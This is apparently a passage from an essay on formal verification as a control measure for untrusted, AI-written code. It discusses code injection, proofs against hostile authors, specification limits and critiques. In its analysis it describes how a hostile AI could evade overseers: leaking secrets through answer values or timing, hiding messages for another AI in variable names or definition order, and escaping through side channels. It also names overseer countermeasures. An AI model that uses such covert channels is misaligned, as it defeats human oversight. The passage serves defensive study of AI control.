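No tool can settle every such formula, as Jaeger and Hardin warned, but an agent could try to prove or refute a particular one. To refute it, the agent would find an input for which the specification permits two results, such as the same accounts listed in two orders. A user could then decide whether leaving that choice open is harmless before an untrusted author takes advantage of it.

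### Whether secure software has to be correct

Some researchers who want models to write software together with security proofs argue that security and correctness are inseparable. In their view, attackers combine small unintended behaviours that look harmless individually into an attack, so no incorrect behaviour is safe to ignore. They also argue that nobody would call a program with glaring security holes correct.

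Two earlier cases fit this argument: the wrong byte count that could make Firefox read outside its buffer, and the small delay that allowed unlimited guesses on Knox's PIN device.

Confinement is a counterexample, however, because it makes many mistakes harmless to everyone but the program's user. None of the errors in early versions of vWasm threatened the sandbox. The researchers also doubt that anybody could collect a useful library of security properties for many programs, because a property has to refer to what a particular program does. That seems right for secrets, since somebody has to label the data, but it is wrong for memory, where a single policy covered all of Necula and Lee's packet filters.

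The claim also depends on what "correct" means. A PKCS#11 device can follow its specification exactly and still leak its keys, so a program that meets its specification can be insecure. If "correct" instead means doing everything the user wants, including keeping secrets, then a correct program is also secure, but no tool can check a program against requirements that nobody has written down.

### The argument from code injection

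A 2026 essay, *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a proof of almost anything gives a great deal of security. It concerns code injection, in which an attacker sends input that makes a program run the attacker's own instructions. New variants appear constantly, and no specification could list them all, but the essay argues that a specification doesn't have to.

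Suppose a proof establishes that a program's behaviour is always among those that the specification allows:

for all inputs i: behaviour(i) ∈ Allowed

Now suppose an attacker could inject any code at all:

for every program b, there is an input i such that behaviour(i) = behaviour of b

If a valid proof shows that a program meets a specification, and the specification forbids even one behaviour that an attacker could program, then an injection that gives the attacker full control must be impossible. Otherwise the attacker could make the program violate the specification. The essay's example is a service that adds positive numbers. One specification states exactly which sum the service must return, and another requires only that every answer be positive. Proving either is enough to rule out the injection, because an attacker with full control could make the service return 0, which both forbid.

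The proof has to describe the machine in enough detail for the injection to be possible in its model. If it treats a list as a mathematical object but the compiled program stores the list in a fixed block of memory, an attacker can overrun that block without contradicting the proof. This is one reason seL4's developers extended their proof to the binary.

The argument also rules out only total control. Suppose the service calls an old, unverified C library to add the numbers, then replaces any answer below 1 with 1. An attacker who completely takes over the library can run any code there and use any files or network connections the library can reach. The service would still meet the looser specification, and a proof that its answers are always positive would still be valid.

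The argument fails against a hostile author, who doesn't need to break in. The account-listing program satisfies a specification that forbids almost every list, yet it leaks the password through the lists that remain. The two specifications of the adding service work equally well against injection, but they give a hostile author very different opportunities. A signed 32-bit cell can hold 2³¹ − 1 positive numbers, so an author who may return any of them can send about 31 bits of a secret in each reply.

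| | "Every answer is positive" | "Every answer is the exact sum" |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker gains full control | excluded | excluded |
| Author returns wrong sums | allowed | excluded |
| Author hides a secret in the answer | up to 31 bits per reply | excluded |
| Author hides a secret in the delay | allowed | allowed |

The essay mentions timing as a kind of requirement that specification writers overlook. It also extends the argument to attackers who overwrite stored data or interfere with a sensor. It argues that either the data didn't matter or the attacker can use it to violate the specification. But data can matter to the user even if changing it doesn't lead to a violation. One of the essay's examples is a shopping agent that must never exceed the customer's credit limit. The agent would obey this rule even if it bought overpriced goods from an accomplice's shop and stopped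 just short of the limit.

ARIA argues similarly in its call that once a proof keeps a program within its specified behaviour, there is "nothing left for the attacker to find". This is a good reason to value even loose specifications against network attackers, but it offers little reassurance when the attacker wrote the code.

### An AI that acts only through proved code

Another proposal adapts Tegmark and Omohundro's guardrails to software. The AI may affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification written by its human overseers. The proposal requires no proof about the AI itself, even if the AI is hostile.

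Supporters of this approach claim less for it than Tegmark and Omohundro do for theirs. They concentrate on pure functions, because logic can express what people want these functions to do. They would not write specifications for human values, since a capable AI would find and exploit the gaps. They concede that proofs don't cover side channels, through which a sufficiently capable AI could probably still escape. They are betting that AI will become very good at writing proofs before it can escape that way, and they regard proof as one layer of defence among several.

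Many programs can satisfy even a full specification, and the AI chooses which one to submit. It could use variable names or the order of definitions to leave a message for another AI that later reads the source. Overseers can partly block such messages by renaming everything mechanically and never showing the original text to another model. They also need to build the proofs in a sandbox like Comparator's.

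The restriction to pure functions also excludes much of what people want AI agents to do. A sorting routine can be a pure function, but a booking agent has to spend money and send messages. For such effects, the overseers would need something like Hu and colleagues' disk mediator, which works because each command matches a request whose meaning everyone agrees on.

### Software that nobody can specify

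In *Specifications Don't Exist*, Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, doubts that such agreement is common. It divides the obstacles into expense and difficulty. Verifying GCC, a huge and widely used C compiler, would be absurdly expensive, but people know how to do it, because CompCert is already a verified compiler. Verifying a web browser is difficult because nobody can say formally what a browser is.

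According to Galois, a useful specification is mathematically clean and helps people reason about the system. It describes a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings, its users agree with it, and it changes little when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels can be specified this way, and they account for most of the successes of formal verification. Galois thinks most other software can't. Some clients have given it a two-slide presentation as the specification, and others 7,000 pages of loosely structured prose. When Galois found that a system didn't match its documents, the client often replied that the difference didn't matter.

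The PDF format has proved hard to formalise, even though it has a published standard and many working readers. Galois spent several years trying. PDF readers compete to open as many files as possible, so each repairs faulty files in its own way, and the same file can look different in two programs. Galois could not classify most of the files in a large collection as good or bad. The specification it finally produced neither matched what real readers do nor expressed an agreed view of what they should do. Galois predicts that once proofs are easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck.

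The best reply is that narrow properties don't require agreement on what the software is for. Galois itself gives the example of Rust's borrow checker, which guarantees that a program has no memory errors without checking what else it does. Similarly, developers can confine a PDF reader without defining what a PDF is, and the confined reader can't steal the user's other files, however it repairs a faulty PDF. But confinement doesn't ensure that the reader displays documents correctly. A hostile reader could still change one digit of a bank account number on an invoice, and if the file is faulty, there may be no agreed answer about which digit was right.

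Better tools might also turn informal wishes into specifications, as Lahiri and Ammann both hope, but in the conversations Galois describes, the client often had no opinion. Even then, an untrusted author will have to pick some behaviour, so it is safer for a user who doesn't care to specify any one of the options before the author chooses.

ARIA's new targets avoid much of this difficulty. SSH and TLS have detailed public standards, and a proof checker's job is mathematically defined. The specifications for the output filter and the agent runtime do not describe what the AI should do.

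### Neural networks and models of the world

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects to the more ambitious proposals. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about a million users, and favours formal verification as one method among many.

One objection is that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle, and that the usual shortcut of treating the computer's rounded arithmetic as exact makes the conclusions irrelevant to the real model. But most of the proposals here check what the AI does and don't need a proof about its parameters. The tank's safety depends on a device that shuts the valve, whatever model opens it. Ammann does want to verify neural networks that control physical systems, by training an AI to find a certificate, a compact object like the tank's invariant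 that is hard to find but much easier to check. That may work for small controllers, but it gives no reason to expect proofs about a model that writes software or holds conversations.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that machines that synthesise DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. A weaker requirement, that the machine never produce anything on a list of known dangerous sequences, is easy to prove, but a hostile customer would order something that isn't on the list.

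For software, the reply to this objection is fairly strong, because the world model for a program mostly describes the processor, which people designed and can specify. Even so, the descriptions used in most proofs leave out time and caches. ARIA's turn from power grids and clinical trials to cybersecurity was partly a move to a world that is easier to model. For physical systems, Ammann proposes to keep checking at run time whether observations still agree with the model. This could reveal that the tank's pipe delivers 12 litres per second instead of 5, but the warning might come only as the tank overflows. With DNA, the first sign of an error could be an illness. In such cases, Hatfield-Dodds's advice to study the threats directly, without a formal model, is hard to fault.

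The remaining objection is to replacing general AI with verified software that AI helps to write. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doubts that it can compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. A restricted tool also doesn't stay restricted, because somebody will turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and passing the answer to a robot.

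Confinement addresses part of this. Under a capability runtime like the one ARIA describes, a loop gives the agent no new authority, however many times it runs. The objection about competition is harder to dismiss. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, agents completed far fewer tasks under security policies, so a developer whose rivals leave out such policies would have a reason to do the same.
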